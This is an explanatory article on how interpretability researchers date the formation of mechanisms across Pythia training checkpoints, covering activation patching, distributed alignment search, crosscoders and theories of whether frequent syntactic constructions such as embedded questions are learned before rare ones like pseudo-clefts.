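# How mechanisms form during language model training, and whether frequent constructions are learned first

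## How a mechanism is followed through training

Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers train a model by running it on large amounts of text, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. This process produces mechanisms that nobody designed. Some parts of a trained network make verbs agree with their subjects, and others link the "who" of a question to the verb it belongs to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability find such parts by intervening on the network and observing the output. Most of this work is on finished models. Studying a finished model can reveal what a mechanism does, but not when it formed or what did the job before it, so researchers investigate those questions using copies of the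 model from earlier in training.

One question is whether frequency determines the order in which mechanisms form. English text contains embedded questions such as "the man knows who the teacher liked" far more often than pseudo-clefts such as "who the dancer is listening to is you". In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) reported that the mechanism reached its final strength earlier for the common construction than for the rare one. Such a result depends on how a mechanism is dated within training, which involves several choices that can each shift the date.

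### Parts, steps and checkpoints

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A training step is one update of the model's parameters, made after processing one batch of tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved at a given step. It is a complete working model, so running a sentence through the checkpoint from step 2,000 gives the output the model would have produced at that point in training.

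Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it through attention heads and MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the word "liked" can take information from the word "who", three words earlier, and add it to the stream at "liked". MLP blocks process each position separately. They consist of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to it in proportion to the response.

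Much of the relevant work uses Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter model with 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons. They all read from and write to a stream of 2,048 numbers per position.

A behaviour usually needs several components working together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest part of the network that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. To test faithfulness, the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit by substituting activations from an input that calls for a different answer, then checks whether the model still gives its original answer. Circuits often contain less than 5 per cent of a model's connections, so passing the test is meaningful evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on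 most of the network.

### The Pythia models and their reruns

Following a circuit back through training requires checkpoints and, ideally, the training text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released both in *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

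Models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the release includes a tool that reconstructs which text went into each batch. In principle, a researcher can count how often a construction had occurred by the step at which its mechanism appears. Biderman and colleagues urge people to count with this tool and not from the Pile as a whole, because the standard Pile has 334 billion tokens and training stopped before the end of it.

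Pythia models of different sizes train on the same text in the same order, so two sizes may learn a construction at the same step because of how the data happened to be shuffled. The result of a single run may also depend on its random starting parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with 45 new runs, using nine new random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches.

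The broad course of training was much the same across seeds. Most measures leave their random baseline near step 1,000, and the linguistic information that a simple classifier can extract from the activations plateaus near step 10,000. But models of the same size trained with different seeds agree only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and finished as clear outliers. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, so any date from Pythia 1B comes from a single run.

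### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Activation patching tests whether a component causes a behaviour by giving it the activation it would have had on a different input. The two inputs form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under study. One pair from Kumon and Yanaka's data, with the continuation that each sentence calls for, is:

- The man knows **who** the teacher liked → "."
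- The man knows **that** the teacher liked → "her"

The sentence can end after "liked" when it contains "who", which already stands for the person the teacher liked, but with "that" the verb still needs an object. Linguists call the link between a displaced phrase such as "who" and the empty position where it is interpreted a filler-gap dependency. To test whether a particular attention head brings the difference between the two sentences to the word "liked", we can use the "who" sentence as the base and the "that" sentence as the source.

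1. Run the model on the source sentence and store the head's output at "liked".
2. Run the model on the base sentence, and when the computation reaches that head, replace its output at "liked" with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities of "." and "her" with those from an ordinary run on the base sentence.

If probability moves from "." towards "her", the head passes on information about the difference between "who" and "that", and later layers use it. The intervention on the head is the only change made directly to the run, so it caused the shift. Repeating the procedure for every component and position shows where the model carries the distinction.

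Patching the whole residual stream at "who" in the lowest layer is nearly the same as swapping the word, and patching the whole stream at "liked" after the last layer swaps the output. Both have large effects in any model that can do the task, so neither is informative. Patching the stream at the layers in between is more useful because it shows the layer at which the effect passes from the filler to the verb. Patching single heads and MLP blocks then shows which components brought it there. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different heads or blocks can leave similar contents in the stream, so a study that patches only the stream may mistake two mechanisms for one.

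### The log-odds effect

The size of the shift needs a number. The usual one comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of methods for intervening on language models. Write $b$ and $s$ for the base and source sentences, $y_b$ and $y_s$ for their continuations, $p$ for the ordinary model and $p^*$ for the patched one:

$$\text{ODDS} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

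The left fraction measures how strongly the untouched model favours the base continuation, and the right fraction measures how strongly the patched model favours the source continuation. If the patch does nothing, the two cancel and the logarithm is zero. Kumon and Yanaka use a variant that follows one token across both sentences. On filler-gap sentences it gives the same average, because each pair enters the data in both directions.

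Here is the sum for one head at two checkpoints, with invented probabilities.

| | Early checkpoint: "." / "her" | Late checkpoint: "." / "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence, no patch | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.01 |
| Base sentence, head patched | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.20 |
| Source sentence, no patch | 0.050 / 0.045 | 0.01 / 0.30 |

At the early checkpoint, the model gives "." twice the probability of "her". After the patch, the ratio of "her" to "." is 0.8, so the effect is log(2 × 0.8) = 0.47, using natural logarithms. At the late checkpoint, the effect is log(40 × 5) = 5.30. The head therefore appears to have done almost nothing early on and a great deal later.

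The last row of the table undermines that conclusion. It gives the probabilities when the model is given the source sentence itself, which amounts to patching everything at once. With those probabilities, the formula gives an effect of log(2 × 0.9) = 0.59 at the early checkpoint and log(40 × 30) = 7.09 at the late one. So the head accounts for 80 per cent of the model's sensitivity to the who/that difference at the early checkpoint and 75 per cent at the late one. The head's share hardly changed, while the sensitivity of the model as a whole grew by a factor of about twelve.

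*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of share as "sufficiency", alongside a measure of necessity. Because the share is a ratio, it is unreliable when the whole-sentence effect is small. If that effect is only 0.02, as it may well be in a model a few hundred steps old, a random fluctuation of 0.01 can produce a share of one half. The raw effect, the share and the accuracy on the task are worth reading together, because any of them alone can mislead early in training.

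### Distributed alignment search, and how far to trust it

Patching a head or a stretch of the residual stream swaps everything that differs between the two runs at that place. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is narrower. It looks for a single direction in the activation vector that carries the feature and swaps only the value along that direction. With $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ as the activations on the two sentences and $a$ as a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

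$$f^*(b, s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

For a two-dimensional example, let $f(b) = (3, 1)$, $f(s) = (-1, 2)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The base has the value 2.6 along $a$, and the source has 1.0. The difference is −1.6, so the formula adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (2.04, −0.28). This vector has the source's value along $a$ and the base's value perpendicular to $a$. In Pythia 1B, the same operation uses vectors with 2,048 dimensions.

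The direction comes from training. The model's own parameters stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts $a$ to make the source's continuation as probable as possible after the swap:

$$\min_a \; -\sum \log p^*(y_s \mid b, s)$$

This lets DAS test whether one direction serves several constructions, which is an advantage over activation patching. It also causes DAS's problems, because the optimiser can find any direction that changes the output, whether or not the model ordinarily uses it.

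Arora and colleagues measured the size of this problem on 29 tasks. On Pythia 1B, DAS reached an average log-odds effect of 10.74. The direction found by a linear probe, a classifier trained to read the feature off the activations without using the model's output, reached only 3.66. They then built control tasks by replacing the correct continuations with arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "give" in place of "he" and "she". No model has a mechanism for this substitution, so any effect DAS achieves on the control comes from its search. After the control effect was subtracted, the probe scored higher than DAS, at 4.24 against 3.34.

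When the experiment was rerun on earlier checkpoints of Pythia 1B, DAS found effects at every one, including step 0, when the parameters are still random. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the mechanism existed before training began. An earlier group had also found substantial effects in an untrained model using a variant of DAS, so the problem is not specific to one benchmark. However, DAS and probing largely agreed on which positions in the sentence matter at each layer, which suggests that DAS is better at locating a mechanism than at measuring its strength.

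Kumon and Yanaka found a different weakness in DAS. They tested directions on sentences from the training vocabulary and templates, and on sentences with entirely different words in a second template. Activation patching gave much the same results on both sets, but DAS did not carry over to the new sentences. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS gave attention output in the early and middle layers lower scores than patching did, so someone relying only on DAS would have attributed more of the mechanism to later layers. DAS results for individual heads were closer to those from patching.

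This is good evidence against DAS as people usually run it, with a few hundred templated sentences. Kumon and Yanaka's training sets had 200 examples per construction, doubled by swapping base and source, and a richer set might yield a direction that generalises. They tried other learning rates and training lengths, with largely the same outcome, but ran each experiment only once. DAS also needs a new direction at each checkpoint, so a rising curve can reflect both the model's mechanism growing stronger and a usable direction becoming easier to find. Running the control task and the new-vocabulary test at every checkpoint, rather than only on the final model, would do much to separate these two effects.

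### Ways of comparing checkpoints

The simplest design applies the same test at every checkpoint. Kumon and Yanaka patched the same sentences at the same positions in Pythia 1B at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000, and compared the maps. Because the map covers every head and block, it also shows components that matter only early in training. The method works poorly when many components share the work. If two hundred neurons each contribute a little, patching them one at a time gives small effects that are hard to tell from noise. If one head can stand in for another, patching either alone understates the importance of both. Yao and colleagues describe early agreement circuits as diffuse, so this is a concern at the early checkpoints used to date when a mechanism forms.

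Searching for the components afresh at each checkpoint handles shared work better, because the search returns sets of components. Tigges and colleagues score every connection between components with a gradient-based estimate of how much corrupting it would change the loss. They then look for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserves at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. They compare the circuits from different checkpoints using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared components divided by the number that occur in either circuit. Two circuits of 20 components with 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. Yao and colleagues do something similar with MLP neurons, ranking them at every checkpoint and keeping the shortest list that passes a threshold. Such scores are approximations, so components with nearly equal scores can swap ranks between checkpoints without any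 real change in the model, and a falling similarity may partly reflect this. Also, when the full model performs very poorly, a circuit that preserves 80 per cent of its performance means little, and Tigges and colleagues call circuits from early checkpoints "generally not meaningful".

Tracing a mechanism back from the finished model, where it is clearest, risks following the wrong components. Tigges and colleagues saw attention heads in Pythia 160M lose a role during training while other heads took it over. Someone who followed only the final heads backwards would date the mechanism to the arrival of the replacements, even though the model was already doing the task with other heads. Tigges and colleagues avoided this error by selecting heads anew at each checkpoint, based on what the heads did. They studied the indirect-object task, where the model must finish "When John and Mary went to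 the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They first worked out the algorithm in the final model and defined a ratio to measure each of its steps, then applied these measures to earlier checkpoints. The algorithm was stable, but they measured it only from the point at which all its types of component were present, so they would have missed a different kind of algorithm before then.

A researcher can also copy the parameters of one component from a late checkpoint into an early one and run the task again. If the early model now succeeds, that component was the only part it lacked. Comparing curves cannot support so strong a conclusion. Failure is harder to interpret, because the late component relies on information in the form that the late model writes to the residual stream. The early model may write the same information differently, or not write it yet.

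Learned features can also be followed across checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints jointly, which avoids having to guess which features in separate dictionaries correspond. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia at about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and sorts the features by whether they matter at one checkpoint, at two or at all of them. Early features tend to respond to particular tokens and then fade. Detectors for grammatical classes, such as nouns derived from verbs, emerge and strengthen, and the change continues after accuracy has levelled off.

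A crosscoder thus searches afresh for features and, unlike the methods above, matches them across checkpoints as part of the search. Its dates are coarse, since three checkpoints leave only two intervals in which to place a change. Checkpoints that lie far apart also produce more dead features (dictionary entries that never activate) and a somewhat worse reconstruction of the activations, although *Crosscoding Through Time* still describes the activations as largely recoverable. Frequency may also affect the crosscoder itself, though this is an inference from how such dictionaries learn and not a reported result. The crosscoder trains on a sample of the same text as the model, so it also sees few examples of rare constructions. Its dictionary could lack a feature for clefts even though the model has one, and rarity would then appear to delay the model's learning when it had only delayed the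 crosscoder's.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, do without a task altogether. They vary the parameters of one attention head at random around their values at a checkpoint, $w^*$, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

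Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss over $n$ pieces of text, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss restrains the random variation. A high estimate means that the head's parameters hold much specific information. In small two-layer models without MLP blocks, the heads' curves start out alike and then separate according to what the heads do. The estimate can also be computed on any kind of text. On computer code, one of two otherwise similar heads for continuing repeated patterns scored higher than the other. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head, the examples on which predictions worsened most were consistent with this difference. The method can therefore connect a component to a kind of data, which is close to what a theory of frequency needs. It does not show how the head treats a given construction, and the theory behind the formula assumes a model at a local minimum of its loss,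 which a half-trained model probably is not. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the values.

### Gaps, clocks and final levels

No method can date a mechanism more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens. Mechanisms that form at steps 600 and 900 both first appear at step 1,000, so it is impossible to tell which formed first. For the same reason, a gradual change that takes 800 steps can look like a jump.

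Most studies also skip many of the available checkpoints, because each one requires a full round of analysis. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends in its course notes that students choose 8 to 15, spaced roughly logarithmically. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how attention heads learn to resolve ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 14M but only 20 of Pythia 410M. Logarithmic spacing suits mechanisms that form early but leaves wide gaps later in training. The last two of Kumon and Yanaka's six checkpoints are 133,000 steps apart, which is 93 per cent of training. These checkpoints can't show whether a mechanism still short of its final strength at step 10,000 reaches it at step 12,000 or at step 100,000.

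Training steps are also an uneven measure of how much a model changes. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which representations change roughly follows the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each update moves the parameters. This speed peaks around step 2,000, when the learning rate reaches its maximum, and then declines. A thousand steps near the peak can therefore change a model more than a thousand steps near the end, so whether a mechanism appears "early" or "late" partly reflects the learning rate schedule. Numerical precision is a smaller problem. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers for all Pythia models because of a known problem with the 16-bit numbers used in their training.

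The two checkpoints in the worked example also matter for dating mechanisms. A low log-odds effect early in training may only mean that the model does not yet show the behaviour, which leaves no effect to attribute to any component, so it is not evidence that a given head is still unformed. Researchers usually count a mechanism as converged when its effect reaches about its final level, so the date depends on that level. Suppose a model's confidence in one construction stops growing at step 4,000, while its confidence in another keeps rising until step 143,000. The log-odds effect will converge much later for the second construction, even if the same heads account for the same share of the effect in both from step 4,000 onwards. Kumon and Yanaka's comparison uses the raw effect, so it cannot by itself distinguish a mechanism that is still forming from one that is complete in a model still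 gaining confidence.

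## Why frequency might set the order, and what else might

Training gives a model more examples of a common construction than of a rare one, so it seems plausible that the mechanism for the common one forms first. This idea is loose enough to fit almost any result, but two more precise versions could be shown to be false and are worth testing.

The weaker version is that models tend to learn frequent patterns earlier. This is a claim about a correlation across many patterns, so it is false if frequency in the training text and learning time are unrelated. Even if the correlation exists, frequency may not be the cause. Common constructions are often shorter and simpler than rare ones, and models may learn them earlier for that reason.

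The stronger version is that when two patterns are equally difficult, the model learns the more frequent one first. One well-measured pair of equally difficult patterns would refute this if the model learned the rarer one first. But without a measure of difficulty that is independent of learning time, a defender can explain away any exception by saying the rarer pattern was easier. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to change how often a pattern occurs in the training text without changing the pattern itself, as the experiments in a later section do.

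"Frequency" can mean three things. Word frequency is how often a word such as "teacher" occurs. Construction frequency is how often a construction such as the embedded question occurs, whatever words fill it. Pairing frequency is how often two particular items, such as a person's name and a birthplace, occur together. A construction can be rare even when nearly all its words are common, as in "who the dancer is listening to is you". Every embedded question helps train a head that links "who" to any verb, but only texts that mention both items in a fact help the model store that fact. Most of the evidence on optimisers below concerns words or artificial tasks, so applying it to constructions is an extrapolation.

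### The simplest prediction

Suppose that a model has to learn several independent skills of equal difficulty. One parameter, $w_i$, measures how far skill $i$ is from complete, and each example that needs the skill contributes a loss of $\tfrac12 w_i^2$. If a fraction $p_i$ of examples need skill $i$, the average loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i \cdot \tfrac12 w_i^2$$

The gradient for $w_i$ is $p_i w_i$. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore multiplies $w_i$ by $1 - \eta p_i$ at every step, and after $t$ steps

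$$w_i(t) = (1 - \eta p_i)^t \, w_i(0)$$

Bringing $w_i$ down to a tenth of its starting value takes about $2.3/(\eta p_i)$ steps, so learning time is proportional to $1/p$. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use this model to explain why plain gradient descent does badly on language. A larger step size doesn't fix this, because it would make the most frequent skill unstable. When they trained the language model GPT-2 Small with plain gradient descent, it made little or no progress on rare words.

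They also describe a case in which frequency makes no difference. If the inputs have almost nothing in common, gradient descent fits each one separately, and rare classes improve as fast as common ones. So a construction should benefit from its frequency only to the extent that its examples train the same parameters. For example, a model that memorised every embedded question as a separate string would not learn the next one any faster.

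### What Adam changes

Engineers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each parameter. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, noted that plain gradient descent is slow to learn rare features and that Adam can take advantage of them.

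If every step used the whole training set, $p$ would cancel in this division and all skills would advance at the same speed. Real training uses batches, and many batches contain no example of a rare pattern. Suppose that a parameter receives a gradient $g$ from each example of the pattern and nothing from any other example. In a batch of $B$ examples, the average gradient has mean $pg$ and, for small $p$, a standard deviation of about $g\sqrt{p/B}$. Adam's average step is then roughly

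$$\eta \cdot \frac{pg}{\sqrt{p^2g^2 + pg^2/B}} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{pB}{1+pB}}$$

An average batch contains $pB$ examples of the pattern. When $pB$ is far below 1, the step is about $\eta\sqrt{pB}$ and learning time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, derived this rule for a linear model, then trained transformers with Adam on random artificial grammars. In a grammar with $V$ symbols, the average symbol frequency is $1/V$. When each symbol could expand in only a few ways, learning time grew as $V^{0.44 \pm 0.03}$, close to a square root. For plain gradient descent, their linear model predicts that learning time grows in proportion to $V$.

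The square-root rule fails when every batch holds many examples, because the step is then about $\eta$ whatever the frequency. This could matter a good deal for Pythia, whose batches contain about 2 million tokens. A construction that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears about 21 times per batch, and by the formula above, Pythia would learn a construction 15 times as common only 2 per cent faster. This is an extrapolation from a very simple model, but it implies that a large frequency effect in Pythia would need an explanation other than scarce examples.

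One possible explanation is that other text also moves the parameters that the pattern uses. If so, that text supplies most of the noise. The noise then no longer shrinks with $p$, but the pattern's own signal still does. The step becomes proportional to $p$, so learning time is again proportional to $1/p$, even with Adam. Heads and neurons in a transformer often serve many patterns, so this may well be the usual case.

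Skills may also form a queue, with the network learning the most frequent first. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two artificial tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times, and progressed rapidly only once the network had finished learning the common one. They explain this with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. When two tasks affect the same parameters, the frequent task has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs until its gradient shrinks. Frequency would then set the order in which skills are learned, but the delay for each skill would depend on how many others come before it.

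Suppose one construction is 15 times as frequent as another, which is about the ratio between the two filler-gap constructions in the next section, and the common one takes 1,000 steps to learn. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Assumption | Time for the rare construction | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, or Adam on heavily shared parameters ($1/p$) | 15 times as long | 15,000 |
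| Adam, private parameters, far less than one example per batch ($1/\sqrt{p}$) | 3.9 times | 3,900 |
| A queue of two skills | about 2 times | 2,000 |
| Adam, private parameters, many examples per batch | about the same | 1,000 |

Even six checkpoints could distinguish some of these. In the checkpoints Kumon and Yanaka examined, a mechanism that finished forming at step 3,900 would first show its final strength at step 4,000, while one that finished at step 15,000 would show it only at the end of training.

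### When two constructions share a component

Two constructions may also share part of their mechanism. Suppose that both use the same attention head to bring "who" to the verb, but the rare one also needs some neurons of its own. If the common construction is 15 times as frequent, the head gets gradient from 16 examples for every one that reaches those neurons. The head should therefore form on the common construction's schedule, and only the neurons should lag. A patching map for the rare construction would show most of its components in place early and a few late. The model's accuracy on the rare construction could still lag by the full amount, since it needs both the head and the neurons.

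Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, tried an artificial version of this with 32 tasks, each combining a private part with one that several tasks share. In the task whose curve they single out, the network learned the private part first, then stopped improving until it learned the shared part. Going by gradient counts alone, we would expect the shared part to come first. Because this is a single selected curve, it shows only that the reverse order can happen.

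### The quantization model

The best-known general statement of the frequency hypothesis comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They conjecture that what a model learns divides into discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model should learn them in that order. If each skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, the order of usefulness is simply the order of frequency. The third part of the conjecture is that these frequencies follow a power law, with the $k$-th most common skill needed on a fraction of examples

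$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Michaud and colleagues built the model to explain why a language model's average loss falls so smoothly with scale even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. On this account, the smooth curve is an average over many sudden gains. To predict when skills are learned during training, they also assume that learning time is proportional to $1/p$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill then takes about 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times as long. If skills were learned in a strict queue, they would take 10 and 100 times as long.

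They tested the idea on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, with a sharp drop in loss on each. The evidence from language is much weaker. To look for skills in the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, then checked whether group sizes followed the expected power law. The slope was −1.24 rather than the predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even a perfect match would have shown only how often the finished model uses its skills, not when it learned them.

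Later work has corrected the timing rule and kept much of the ordering. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that $1/p$ fits plain gradient descent, and that the quantization model underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In their own runs on the same kind of subtask, the best Adam settings gave results between the $1/p$ rule and a strict queue. Minniti and colleagues replace the rule with

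$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $\kappa$ is how hard a skill is to acquire given what the network already has. With 64 artificial tasks of matched complexity, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. This is about as favourable a setting as the stronger version of the hypothesis could ask for, and the order still isn't perfect. They haven't tested the theory on natural language.

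### Rival explanations

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating skills as independent is a limitation, and suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Prerequisites are one of four alternatives to frequency as an explanation for the order of learning, and each leads to different predictions.

If **difficulty** sets the order, models learn simple patterns first even when harder ones are more common, and equalising the frequencies leaves the order unchanged. One well-known regularity fits both difficulty and frequency. Trott's *How a model got its weights* recounts that small models' predictions first come to resemble the frequencies of single words, near step 1,000, and then those of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn. Difficulty predicts this progression because longer sequences are harder to learn, and frequency predicts it because any given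 five-word sequence is rarer than the words in it.

The artificial grammars of Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta separate the two better. In these grammars, the last of four symbols depends closely on the third and more remotely on the first two. Both dependencies occur in every training sequence, so neither is more frequent. Nevertheless, when each symbol could expand in many ways, transformers learned the close dependency in time proportional to $V$ and the remote one in time proportional to $V^3$, with a long plateau between them.

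**Cue reliability** is how well one part of a pattern predicts the next token. "Who" is an imperfect cue to a missing object, because in "the man knows who liked the teacher" the object is present and the subject is missing. If reliability governs the order, a rare construction with a reliable cue can be learned before a common one with an unreliable cue. The same grammars offer some evidence for this. When each symbol had only a few expansions, the next symbol was much easier to predict from context, and transformers learned both dependencies in a single drop in loss, in a time proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. The number of symbols, and so their average frequency, was the same in both kinds of grammar. However, reducing the number of expansions changes more than reliability, and nobody in this line of work has yet varied the reliability of one cue in ordinary text while holding its frequency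 fixed.

**Prerequisites** matter when one component is useless until another exists. A network should make no progress on a pattern that depends on a prerequisite until the prerequisite is in place, and then improve quickly, however frequent the pattern is. Staggered learning curves are weak evidence for this, because the queue described earlier produces them too. Frequency can also determine whether one task acts as a prerequisite for another. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the second could build on the answer to the first. When the second task was 1.1 times as frequent as the first, the networks learned the first task first. When it was 5 times as frequent, they mostly learned the second task first, apparently by a direct route that didn't need the first.

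**Indirect evidence** is practice that a construction gets from its relatives. Liu, Liu and colleagues include a version of it in their theory, where the speed at which skill $i$ improves is proportional to

$$\sum_k C_{ik}\, p_k\, u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is how much of skill $k$ the network has yet to learn, and $C_{ik}$ is the overlap between skills $i$ and $k$, which is 1 for a skill with itself. Suppose a rare construction has an overlap of 0.5 with one that is 15 times as common. At the start of training, the rare one gets 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 units of signal and the common one gets 15.5, so a 15-fold difference in frequency becomes a 1.8-fold difference in learning speed. The rare construction gets less help as the network has less of the common one left to learn, and if the overlap is negative, the common construction slows the learning of the rare one. If this is right, the combined frequency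 of a family of constructions should predict learning times better than each construction's own count. The formula matches simulations of abstract skills but was not tested on language data.

### A common order of skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared whole models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which every model learns skills in much the same order and learns complex skills after the simpler ones they combine. They tested models on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word, or translating it and then putting it in capitals. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

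With a threshold of 80 per cent, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings and word forms, then translation, then many harder tasks. Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their parts, as expected if the parts are prerequisites. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task came before one of its parts, and in 3 before both.

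Difficulty could explain such a stable order, but so could frequency, since large collections of text probably contain many of these patterns in similar proportions. A comparison of Amber and Crystal, two models from the same project, is slight evidence against frequency. One trained mostly on natural language and the other on much more code, yet the orders in which they learned skills had a correlation of 0.87. A proper test would require counting how often each skill occurs in the two training mixtures and checking whether the skills whose frequency differed most changed places in the order. Liu, Sun and colleagues don't report these counts.

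Their result also depends on how they decide when a model has learned a skill. When they used the point at which a model reached half or 80 per cent of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach a share of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. But studies of mechanisms usually define convergence relative to the final level, which is closer to the measure that largely removes the common order. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, or roughly 9,500 Pythia steps, which is too far apart to show the order of grammatical mechanisms that form in the first few thousand steps.

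## Filler-gap constructions in Pythia: the common one converges first

Some English filler-gap constructions are far more common than others, but language models seem to process them with largely the same components. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment on frequency, because the number of training examples varies while the mechanism stays roughly the same.

### Seven constructions with a gap

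In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who" and the gap is the empty position after "liked". Several words can separate a filler from its gap, so a model that used only the last two or three words couldn't determine whether "liked" still needs an object. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, studied seven such constructions and paired each with a similar sentence that has no gap. They estimated how common the constructions are by searching the English Web Treebank (EWT), which they used as a sample of 16,622 grammatically annotated sentences from the web.

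| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count in EWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → "was" | The boy and the man liked → "him" | 504 |
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked → "." | I know that the man liked → "him" | 308, both kinds together |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked → "." | I wonder if the man liked → "him" | (as above) |
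| Direct question | Who did the man like → "?" | Did the man like → "him" | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → "." | It was clear that the man liked → "the boy" | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → "was" | That the man liked → "it" | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → "." | Actually, the man liked → "the boy" | 6 |

Clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was the boy") split a statement in two to emphasise one part of it. Topicalization moves a phrase to the front of the sentence.

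### Transfer between constructions

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions in the residual stream of Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a direction found on one construction also works on another. For example, they could find a direction on clefts and use it to intervene on "I know that the man liked". If the model then ends the sentence instead of supplying "him", the direction also carries the information about gaps for embedded questions.

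They used two controls to check less interesting explanations for such transfer. A direction might represent any long-distance relation, so they tested it on subject-verb agreement, where "are" follows "the boys that the man liked". It might also just make a full stop more likely, so they tested it on sentences without fillers, where the choice between "." and "him" depends only on whether the verb takes an object. At every position in short sentences, transfer between filler-gap constructions was stronger than transfer to either control.

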